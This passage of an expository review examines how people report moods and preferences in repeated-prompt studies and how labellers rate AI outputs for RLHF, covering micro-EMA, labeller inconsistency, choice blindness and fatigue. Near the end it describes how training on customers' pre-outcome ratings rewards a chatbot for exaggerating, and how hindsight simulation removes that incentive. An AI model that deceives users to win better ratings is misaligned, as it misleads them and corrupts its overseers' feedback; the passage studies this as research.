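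The people who felt more burdened by frequent prompts did not obviously give worse answers. Hasselhorn and colleagues checked whether their students had begun to answer more uniformly, which would make reported mood vary less from one prompt to the next. Mood varied slightly less with nine prompts a day than with three, but the difference could easily be chance. A later analysis of the same experiment, in *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies on participant burden*, found that prompt frequency didn't affect careless answering.

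Questionnaire length did affect the answers in a second experiment by Hasselhorn and colleagues. They gave 282 students either 33 or 82 questions three times a day, which took about 1.7 or 3.9 minutes each time. Students given the long version didn't report more burden or answer fewer prompts, but their reported mood varied less and was less strongly related to how sociably they said they had been behaving. They may have started to answer out of habit, so a high response rate doesn't guarantee careful answers.

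In these experiments, the effort each prompt requires seems to matter more for the quality of answers than the number of prompts does. But the experiments tested no more than nine or twelve prompts a day, and most participants knew they would be paid for answering. Differences in questionnaire length also have to be large to matter. Businelle and colleagues compared 15 questions with 25 and found no significant effect on compliance.

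### A year of questions on a watch

The closest test of frequent, low-effort asking uses micro-EMA, in which each prompt contains one question that takes a few seconds to answer with a single tap. *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)* (Ponnada, Wang et al., 2025) followed Americans aged 18 to 29 for up to a year. For four days roughly every two weeks, participants received hourly phone surveys. On most other days, a smartwatch vibrated four times an hour, or about 62 times in a waking day, and displayed a question like "Feeling stressed now?" Participants had 20 seconds to tap "Yes," "Sort of" or "No," and another three seconds to undo a mistake.

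| | Phone survey | Watch question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per hour | 1 | 4 |
| Questions per prompt | 18 to 23 | 1 |
| Typical number of answers to choose from | 5 | 3 |
| Delivered prompts answered | 70.7% | 80.0% |
| Scheduled prompts answered | 63.7% | 63.4% |
| Burden after 12 months (from 19 to 95) | 47.3 | 41.7 |

The 177 people in the analysis answered about 1.37 million watch questions. They answered a larger share of the prompts that reached them on the watch than on the phone, but about 21% of scheduled watch prompts never arrived, compared with 10% of phone prompts. Watches were often off, low on battery or set to "do not disturb." Some people may have silenced the watch because the questions annoyed them. If so, the 80% figure overstates how acceptable the method was.

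Participants could earn up to $100 a month for the phone surveys and received no monthly payment for answering the watch, although they could keep it if they answered more than half of its prompts. They still rated the watch as less burdensome. The difference in response was largest among 19 people whom the researchers had removed from the study for missing too many phone surveys. They answered 52% of delivered phone surveys and 70% of delivered watch questions. (The paper calls them 2.25 times more likely to answer the watch, but that is a ratio of odds. The share of prompts they answered was about a third higher.)

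About one watch prompt in ten was a check question, such as "Do pigs fly?", and people answered about 93.5% of these correctly. Random guesses on a yes-or-no question are right half the time, so we would expect this score if 13% of answers were blind guesses and the rest were correct. The true share of guesses could be lower, because accidental taps would also produce errors. However, an odd question about pigs may get people's attention, and they could still tap "No" without thinking when asked about stress after hundreds of similar prompts.

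A smaller study offers more direct evidence that people read such questions. In *Measuring Criterion Validity of Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (Micro-EMA)*, Ponnada, Thapa-Chhetry and colleagues (2021) asked 17 unpaid volunteers 72 times a day for a week how active they were, and compared 15 volunteers' answers with readings from a motion sensor on the ankle. The sensors recorded more movement when people reported more activity. This relationship disappeared when the researchers replaced the real answers with random ones. The result rules out the possibility that people tapped at random all the time, but not that their attention lapsed occasionally.

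The results of the year-long study describe people who tolerate prompts unusually well, because the study lost many others before the analysis began. The researchers recruited 250 people but gave watches only to people who first completed at least eight phone surveys on each of four days. They then analysed only those who had stayed for at least six months, and removed two who had done badly on the check questions. One of the two had a faulty watch, and the other admitted to answering carelessly, which is the behaviour that matters most here.

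The phone and watch surveys also differed in several ways, including the number of questions, the response options, the device and the pay. The study shows that some people will answer one-tap questions all day for a year, but not that asking so often is harmless, because nobody received the same watch question at a lower rate. The questions about moods and behaviour came from a set of 30, so each appeared only about twice a day on average.

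*Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Using Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Ponnada, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which a smartwatch chose questions at random and sometimes repeated one immediately. One participant complained that "it feels like I'm answering the same question over and over again." For the main study, the researchers prevented immediate repeats, added questions about things like pets and commuting, and wrote more than 250 different thank-you messages, whereas a thumb icon for rating AI responses stays the same each time.

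Each tap also carries very little information. Information theorists measure this in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. With three equally likely options, an answer carries log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, and with five it carries 2.3. If someone answers "No" 80% of the time, "Sort of" 15% and "Yes" 5%, each answer carries only about 0.9 bits on average. A full day of watch prompts yields at most 62 answers, while 15 phone surveys of 18 questions each yield 270.

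Ponnada and colleagues suggest that quick questions like these could give AI developers more insight than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do. Most of the gain would have to come from asking about different things, such as accuracy one day and tone the next, because offering "Sort of" alongside yes and no adds at most 0.6 bits of information per answer.

### How answers change over repeated prompts

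Experiments that vary the number of prompts per day don't directly show how people respond as the same questions are repeated. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026), Stone, Schneider and colleagues report that 706 American adults took 32% less time to answer by the end of a week of prompts, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. People may only have become familiar with the buttons. But Stone and colleagues also cite a study in which the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts, and interviews in which people said they had coped with a study lasting many months by answering quickly and more neutrally.

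These changes can happen without the response rate falling. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, cite an analysis of 454 people in nine clinical studies. Response rates stayed at about 80%, but careless answers became more common and answers varied less over time, which looks like satisficing.

Eisele and colleagues found that compliance fell over the two weeks at a similar rate however often people were prompted, and that the attention people reported held up slightly better with nine prompts a day than with three. If carelessness depended only on the number of prompts so far, people prompted nine times a day should have become careless three times as fast. Boredom may therefore depend more on how many days a study has lasted than on how many questions people have answered, though two weeks is a short time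 to test this.

People may also report more of something, often negative feelings, when a study begins than they do later, for no apparent reason. This is called "initial elevation." Stone and colleagues report that Patrick Shrout and colleagues found small to medium effects in four studies in 2018, and that Farid Anvari and colleagues found a strong effect among several thousand students in 2023. Later evidence is mixed. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* reports that both the average answer and the spread of answers differed between the first day of a diary study and a week later. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no initial elevation.

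Where the effect occurs, it's hard to say whether the early answers are too high or the later ones too low. If the early ones are too high, the problem is worse for people who are asked rarely. For example, if a person's first answer is 10 points too high and the rest are accurate, a single survey is wrong by 10 points, while the average of 20 prompts is wrong by only half a point. Developers who trust an occasional careful survey more than frequent quick ratings should consider this possibility.

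Repeated questions can also change the people who answer them, an effect researchers call reactivity. In Businelle and colleagues' experiment, 84.6% of participants said the questions had made them more aware of their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Toledo and colleagues cite a ten-day study in which women at risk of heart disease took about 800 extra steps on the first day. In other cases only the reporting changes. Stone and colleagues describe research from the 1990s in which people who answered a series of questions about anxiety began to apply a stricter standard for what counted as anxious. Their scores could then fall even though they felt no better.

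Researchers need an independent measure to tell whether people have changed or only their reports have. Toledo and colleagues used motion sensors, which their 315 participants wore on their thighs. Participants also reported how long they had been active or sitting, five times a day for a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to report on either the last five minutes or the last two hours.

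For reports about the last two hours, the fitted curve for reported activity fell by about three minutes per hour relative to the sensor data by the middle of the week, then mostly recovered by the end. Reports about the last five minutes showed no such decline. Reconstructing two hours takes more memory and judgment, so the way people answer is more likely to change.

Questions about the present are the easiest to answer consistently, but the experiments on snacks and films suggest that choices about the present are also the most open to present bias. People asked "What do you want right now?" could accurately report a temptation that they would rather not act on.

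### Experiences in the moment and in memory

Momentary reports and later memories can disagree even when people answer both carefully. Kahneman and colleagues showed this in 1993 by asking people to hold a hand in painfully cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When people chose which trial to repeat, most picked the longer one.

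The usual explanation is the peak-end effect, in which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final one. Suppose someone rates their pain at 8 out of 10 in both half-minutes of the short trial, and at 8, 8 and 5 in the long one. The long trial has more total pain, 21 points rather than 16. But the average of the peak and the end is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so people remember the long one as less bad.

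In this case the momentary reports seem the better guide, since few people would knowingly choose extra pain. Every hour also counts for a patient with chronic pain, whether or not they remember it later. But a memory can differ from the average of momentary reports without being mistaken. Someone walking up a mountain may report being cold, tired and bored at most prompts, and a month later call it the best day of the year. They may have forgotten how unpleasant it was, but they may also value having reached the top, which no prompt on the way up could have recorded.

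People also decide what to do again largely from memory, so remembered judgments may predict their choices better even when they describe the experience less accurately. The timing of a question doesn't by itself make the answer a true preference, so designers have to choose it based on what they want to learn. They can ask often during an activity to learn how it feels, or ask later to learn whether people think it was worth doing.

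### From moods to preferences

The main limitation of this research is that most of it concerns moods and behaviour rather than preferences. Only six of the 30 regular questions on the watches concerned deliberate processes, such as intending to do something healthy, and even an intention isn't a choice between two options. Applying the findings to preferences therefore requires inference, which is stronger for some findings than for others.

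The comparison between reporting stress and reporting preferences is most convincing for effort and attention. People have to notice a prompt, read it and choose an answer whatever the question is about, so long questionnaires probably tire people who are comparing products much as they tire people who are reporting stress. Findings about drift are harder to apply to preferences, because a person asked about stress can check how they feel, whereas a person comparing two unfamiliar options may have to construct a preference. Repeated questions might then make the answers more consistent without making them more accurate, as in the noise experiments, and a motion sensor can't measure which option someone really prefers.

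EMA studies also differ from product ratings in who answers and when. Participants in EMA studies have agreed to answer, usually for money, and researchers often train them and follow up when they stop responding. Prompts mostly come at random or scheduled times, so the reports cover both good and bad moments. Ratings in a product come from users who choose to give them, right after the thing they are rating.

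Cravings are closer to preferences than moods are, and EMA researchers often study people who are trying to resist a craving. Eisele and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which 110 smokers who were trying to quit answered questions either once or six times a day for four weeks. As in the student experiments, frequency did not change compliance. A similar experiment could also compare the two groups' reported cravings to test whether frequent questions change what people want. Breath tests for smoking would help show whether the groups differed in more than how they answered.

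## Experiments with people who label AI output

Most people in the phone and watch studies described their own moods and habits. Paid labellers judge AI outputs, often dozens in one sitting, and developers train AI systems on their answers. Researchers have varied what labellers see, what they believe about the AI and how the question is worded. They have also searched existing datasets for people who judged the same thing twice. Hardly any of this work varies how often people answer, so it is mainly evidence about the effects of wording and effort.

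### Teaching people what to count

Training a reward model requires an assumption about what people are judging. Suppose someone watches two short clips of a delivery van in a simple computer game and picks the one they prefer. They might add up the points the van earns in each clip, or they might consider which clip leaves the van better placed to win. If the training method assumes the wrong one, the model can learn the wrong preferences even when people answer carefully.

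Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether designers could bring people's answers into line with the model's assumption. In their game, a move on plain road costs 1 point, a coin gives 1 point back and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants learned these values before judging any clips. Under the "partial return" model, people prefer the clip in which the van earns more points. Under the "regret" model, they prefer the clip whose moves fall less far short of the best possible play. If V is the best score still available from a given square, then in a game without chance events

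regret = V(start) − (points earned + V(end))

Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination, so V(start) is 45. In one clip it drives three squares straight ahead, which earns −3 points and leaves 48 available, for a regret of 0. In the other it drives three squares the wrong way and picks up a coin on the last one, which earns −2 points but leaves only 42 available, for a regret of 5. Both models apply the Bradley-Terry formula to their own quantities. If the points aren't rescaled, partial return predicts that 73% of people will prefer the clip with the coin, while regret predicts that 99% will prefer the clip where the van drives straight ahead.

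Ana's two replies differ in much the same way, since praise for her email feels good at once and advice to wait leaves her in a better position. The parallel is loose because most training of language models treats a reply as a single step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between the preference models then largely disappear. They expect their methods to matter more for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

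The researchers ran three main experiments. In the first, people saw each clip's partial return or its regret on screen, with no instruction to use it. A developer couldn't normally show these numbers, because calculating them requires the point values that the system is meant to learn. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a new game about a spaceship. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

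The table gives the share of answers that agreed with each model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to move towards that model.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
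| Trained people, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Each type of intervention worked for at least one model, but only displaying the quantities worked for both every time. Training people on regret did not carry over to the new game, and changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return.

When asked simply which path they preferred, people gave answers that matched the regret model about 70% of the time and the partial return model about 55%, so they were mostly considering what would happen after the clip ended. However, the points went to a cartoon van, so they had no reason to be tempted by immediate gains.

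Asking about "immediate outcomes" moved answers by only ten percentage points. Anyone who took the new question literally would have agreed with partial return almost every time, apart from ties and miscounts. Many people seem to have kept answering the question they found natural. A developer who rewrites a rating form to ask about long-term usefulness might likewise see ratings change less than they would if people took the new question literally.

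In another version of the game, the van could enter tunnels that dropped it somewhere at random. A third model, "change in expected return", counted the luck of where the van landed, whereas regret measured only how good the decisions were. To favour the third model, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Agreement with it barely rose, from 67.8% to 69.4%. On a more sensitive test, the same wording unintentionally moved answers significantly towards regret.

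These samples were very small. Nine people gave about 50 answers each, and the significance tests treated each answer as independent evidence, so one or two people with unusual habits could account for much of a ten-point difference. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Either people learned the game better from the regret lessons, or the groups ended up with different kinds of people.

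Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the failure in the new game. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return. But they rated the difficulty at 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), which doesn't suggest exhaustion. They also rated their ability to do the calculation lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0, so the task may have been too hard. The control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

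Labels that agree more with a model don't necessarily describe people's wishes better. People trained on partial return in the original game rated their own agreement with its rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. The system also learned less well from the partial return labels than from labels by untrained people. When two clips have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the value of every move raises both totals equally, so even labels that follow the partial return rule perfectly can leave out information the system needs about whether a longer journey is good or bad.

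### What people believe the AI can do

Two labellers who both want a self-driving car's passengers to arrive alive could still choose different roads if they disagree about how well the car drives. A short road along a cliff suits a perfect driver, and a longer inland road suits a clumsy one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this kind of disagreement in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

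Participants were randomly assigned to watch a simulated car driving well, to watch it drifting across lanes and crashing, or to watch neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally. One video in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower driving with more margin for error. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people.

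People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would prefer more cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

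The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. This could have distorted the result, because a video of a crash may change how confident people feel as well as what they prefer. If someone still liked the fast car but felt less sure after the video, their answer would be excluded. Analyzing all the answers would avoid this problem.

These people were responding reasonably, since a crash is good evidence about a car. But the reward model has no record of the reason behind their answer, just as it has none when a rating slider opens at 70. If the trained car turns out to drive very well, the label is too cautious. Dandekar and colleagues also simulated agents that sometimes moved at random near a cliff. The agents usually did best when the simulated labeller had an accurate belief about how often they moved at random.

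Chatbot users also form beliefs about how much to trust an assistant. Someone who has just caught an assistant inventing a quotation might rate its next confident answer lower, even if that answer is correct. Frequent ratings would reflect each change in trust, while an occasional rating would depend on which replies the person remembered.

Labellers may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people answered differently when they believed an AI would learn from their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Such an answer is a considered view about how AI should behave, but it may not predict well what that person would choose for themselves.

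### Similar prompts with different scores

The earlier figures for unstable labels came from the reanalysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, who looked for cases where one person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found this in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%). Both percentages depend heavily on which items count as similar.

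For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had people from many countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the person rated every reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to rate at each turn.

Ghafouri and colleagues matched pairs by the similarity of their prompts, using software that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares the lists. They didn't require the replies to match. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, a person gave different scores to different answers to the same question, as the task required.

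This problem is clearer in a robustness check in the same paper, which applies the same similarity cutoff to a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. The inconsistent share rises from 19.9% to 54.9%. Four replies to one opening message make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 pairs, and the wider pool probably consists largely of pairs that share an opening message. The inconsistent share stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If people were reacting erratically to small differences between prompts, the share should have been lower for identical prompts.

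The best evidence of instability in PRISM is therefore a set of 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and model, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average. These include the greeting that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. The earlier conversation could still differ, though, and a polite "You're welcome!" may become tiresome by the fourth time. Some of the repeats may also have appeared on a single screen, since both replies in later turns came from the same model, which could easily produce the same short pleasantry twice. A gap between those scores would still be noise, but it wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind over time.

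Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases themselves. They called 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts (such as a high score for a reply that merely repeated the prompt) and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. They sorted mainly by whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could hold one about a greeting, and then reported that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar pleasantries were non-attitudes. This pattern mostly follows from how they defined the categories, though they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look identical in the data.

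### Separating noise from sway in harm ratings

In *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, without seeing any AI reply. The 35.7% figure comes from seven pairs of prompts rated by 100 people, and four of those pairs differ in substance. For example, one prompt about gaining children's trust online concerns children under 12, while its partner concerns teenagers aged 14 to 16. A careful person could reasonably score these two prompts 15 points apart.

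The other three pairs make nearly the same request in different words. On those, 29% of people's paired scores differed by more than 15 points. The averages give more information than that single figure:

| Subject of the pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
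| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and the reactor have almost the same share of large gaps. The app's gaps are noise, because people moved in both directions and the averages stayed about equal. For the reactor, scores averaged 15 points higher with the first wording, so the wording seems to have swayed people's answers.

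Wording alone may not explain the different responses to paired prompts, because the prompts may also differ in meaning. The first reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone could read the first as sabotage and the second as a reckless attempt to get more electricity. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and another might have chosen differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also gave two rewordings to 15 new participants, and one significantly changed the average score.

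They report that filtering out inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure may combine two separate comparisons. To get verdicts, they repeatedly drew five people at random and checked whether most of them had rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed 11. The total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the dataset is that size, filtering out inconsistent people changed about 11% of verdicts.

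Removing any half of the raters would change some verdicts. If 52% of people consider a prompt harmful, a majority of a five-person panel will call it harmless almost half the time, and a slightly different pool of raters can reverse the verdict. Repeatedly removing a random half of the raters would show how many reversals to expect by chance. Only reversals beyond that number would count as evidence against the inconsistent raters.

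### Whether strict raters only look consistent

The less consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points lower, and it matters how Ghafouri and colleagues decided who was inconsistent. They didn't use repeated questions. They grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and for each person and theme calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within the theme / variance of random sets of that person's scores

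A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores for self-harm prompts vary as much as their scores for prompts picked at random. Most people's ratios were below 1, so they scored related prompts more alike than random ones. But prompts within a theme aren't equally harmful, so the measure can make careful people look less consistent. Someone who scores a worried question differently from a dangerous one will have a higher ratio than someone who gives both the same score.

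The scale's upper limit adds to the problem. Suppose one person gives five self-harm prompts scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and a stricter person would score each one 30 points higher. The scale stops at 100, so the stricter person's scores are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the variance falls from 200 to 16. If both people's scores across all themes have a variance of 1,000, their ratios are 0.2 and 0.016. The stricter person then appears about twelve times as consistent, even though both people agree on which prompts are worse.

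Dividing by a person's own overall variance was meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale. This works if the ceiling reduces both variances equally, but not if harmless prompts still score near zero, because these keep the overall variance high while scores for the harmful themes cluster at 100. The ceiling could therefore produce at least part of the strong correlation (−0.65) between people's inconsistency and their average harm score. It is also a possible reason for the 13-point gap, besides careless slips, which can only lower a high score. Repeating prompts that most people score near 50 would help to separate these two explanations, because those scores can move in either direction.

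Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted the ratio. It varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between people (0.008). Developers looking for bad labels would probably do better to examine themes than to screen out certain kinds of people.

PluriHarms also provides evidence that its data contains real differences of opinion. It reports that predictions tailored to each person were significantly more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. If most answers were random, a person's past scores would be little help in predicting their next one. Part of the improvement could come from habits such as always using the high end of the scale, but even these are more stable than random answers.

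### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people know their own preferences. They asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

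Wu (2026) repeated the trick with AI replies in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies and picked the better one in each. After half of these choices, a new page showed one reply, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. Thirty-nine people missed all four.

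One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which connected the name with the planet Venus. The page then displayed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it for being specific and accurate. But the written justifications as a whole are less dramatic than this example:

| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
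| Details of the reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped reply | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

In over a third of cases, people defended their original choice while looking at the other reply. They may have been writing from memory without rereading. People who criticised the displayed reply but didn't mention a swap also counted as having missed it. Eleven people objected at least once, and another nine described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of those nine may have noticed at the time and not wanted to argue with the website, although the questionnaire could have made them suspicious in hindsight.

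The swaps came after people had clicked, and an ordinary labelling system would have stored the original click. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 91% of labels, or any labels, are wrong. It also doesn't show that preferences were unstable, because nobody made the same comparison twice. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels, but the people in this experiment didn't flip any.

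The result casts doubt on using written reasons to check labels. If someone presses the wrong button and the next page asks why they preferred that reply, they may well supply a reason, and the mistake then looks like a considered judgment. Showing both replies again beside the question would be a better safeguard. Wu's page displayed only one reply, which made swaps harder to spot than on platforms that keep showing both.

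A false record of people's preferences might also change what they want later. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices, and others in which reversed answers on a political survey shifted voting intentions. Similarly, an assistant that regularly reminded users of what they had "preferred" could turn an accidental tap into a lasting preference. Nobody has yet tested this with AI replies.

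Weak preferences probably made the swaps easier to miss. Participants' choices agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Many pairs must have been close calls or matters of taste, and participants had little reason to object when the page showed a reply they liked almost as much as the one they had chosen.

### Ratings and pairwise choices

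PRISM used ratings because they hold more information than rankings. Scores of 90 and 85 produce the same ranking as scores of 90 and 20, but the ratings show that the first reply won by much more in the second case. Ratings can also show that both replies were terrible. A developer can convert ratings into a ranking but can't recover the ratings from a single ranking.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that placing a reply on a long scale takes more thought than picking a winner, which adds noise, and that one person's 60 may be another's 80. They hid the number for each slider position to limit anchoring. Suppose one reply deserves 10 points more than another, and each rating carries a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The difference between the two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 28, and the worse reply will score higher 36% of the time. Someone who reads the two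 replies side by side may pick the better one more often, because they can look directly for the differences.

People in PRISM saw several replies together, so their ratings were partly comparisons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply gives the rater no alternative to judge against and records only two grades of quality.

Pairwise choices have the drawbacks already seen with road-safety programmes and self-driving cars, and they force an answer unless the form lets people decline to choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let people answer "can't tell". People who had not been trained in a rule gave that answer for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 of 500 after training on partial return. Having a rule made people more decisive, though not more certain that the rule was right. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers, but such answers could be used to train a reward model,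 as evidence that two clips are close.

A few researchers have tried to record annotators' doubt directly. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compares simple choices, five-point ratings and a format that lets people express hesitation separately from support or opposition. Fifteen professional annotators took part, five per format, and the researchers tracked how speed and quality changed over long sessions. With groups that small, one careless or unusually patient person could determine which format came out best.

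### Fatigue and repeated labels

Tired labellers may repeat the same label instead of judging each item. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches, and measured how many times in a row each gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs lengthened steadily for two of the three people. Agreement between the labellers fell most steeply in the batches where runs of five or more became common.

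If the chance of repeating the previous label is q, the average run of identical labels has a length of 1/(1 − q). A rise from 1.45 to 1.8 therefore means the chance of a repeat rose from about 31% to 44%. This is consistent with people labelling without paying attention, but a change in the texts could have the same effect. With three equally common labels in random order, an attentive person would repeat the previous label a third of the time. If 60% of the texts were positive and the rest were split equally between neutral and negative, that figure would be 44%. An uneven mix can also lower the usual agreement score, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Giving each person the batches in a different random order would separate the effect of tiredness from that of the texts.

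Another way to check whether people judge consistently is to repeat items. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) asked five people to mark uses of antithesis in research papers that annoyed them, for whatever reason. In every batch, 40 items from early in each person's sequence appeared again later under new identifiers, so that people would judge them afresh. This method works for annoyance and for preferences about AI replies, which have no right answer, because it compares each person's judgments only with their own.

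Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking labellers' consistency by repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful labellers. If a labeller matches their earlier answer on 16 of 20 items, their true rate of consistency could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to nearly 100%.

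None of these experiments randomly assigned labellers to different time limits or numbers of sessions per week, so the evidence that rushing makes labels worse is indirect. The kidney studies count somewhat against that claim, because people who answered more slowly were no more consistent. A simple experiment could have one group judge 200 pairs in an afternoon and another judge 20 a day for ten days, with the same pairs repeated in both groups without the labellers being told.

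As with the kidney choices, repeating a question can't show whether a labeller whose answer changed was learning or getting tired. One of the five people judging antithesis said that reading so many examples had changed what they noticed. Retesting labellers after a week off could help tell the two apart, since the effects of tiredness should fade sooner than those of learning.

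## Immediate ratings of AI compared with later ones

Users have to live with the replies they judge, which paid labellers rarely do, and their opinions can change. Ana, for example, gave a thumbs-up to praise for her angry email, but a week later she rated that praise 35 out of 100. Recent studies have asked people to rate the same AI advice twice, or have followed their opinions of an AI for several weeks. Early and late ratings can differ for at least three reasons. People may have learned something new, such as how the advice turned out. Their first rating may have reflected present bias. Or they may have changed, so that they would now judge even a new reply differently.

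These causes can look identical in the ratings. Suppose a rating is the pleasure of reading a reply plus β times the benefit a person expects from it later, where β is below 1 for someone with present bias. By the second rating both are in the past, so β no longer applies. In this invented example, the reply ends up doing 4 units of harm:

| Cause of the gap | First rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
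| New information | expects 5 units of benefit: 3 + 5 = 8 | has learned of the harm: 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Present bias, with β at 0.5 | foresees the harm: 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Changed person | foresees the harm but loves praise: 6 − 4 = 2 | has tired of praise: 3 − 4 = −1 |

With thumb icons, all three people would go from up to down.

### Shopping advice before and after the outcome

The clearest evidence about new information comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which chatbots advised customers in an imaginary shop who were choosing between three products, such as televisions. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and wanted to pay as little as possible. Only the chatbot could see the products' features, so the customer had to ask about them.

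The researchers scored every decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. In one example, television A cost $1,860 and C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unknown. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

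Liang and colleagues then trained two versions of the chatbot on comparisons between the service at two shops. For one version, the judge chose the better service without knowing how the purchase had turned out. For the other, the judge was first told whether the product met the customer's requirement. They call this second method "hindsight simulation" because nobody bought anything. The training feedback came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as the judge.

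Hindsight should help because customers who haven't yet seen the product can only rate what they expect, and a chatbot can raise their expectations by exaggerating. Training on those ratings rewards exaggeration. When the rater knows the outcome, a false promise no longer improves the rating. Simulated outcomes needn't be accurate, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Mistakes in the simulation then make the ratings less accurate, but the chatbot can't get a better rating by lying.

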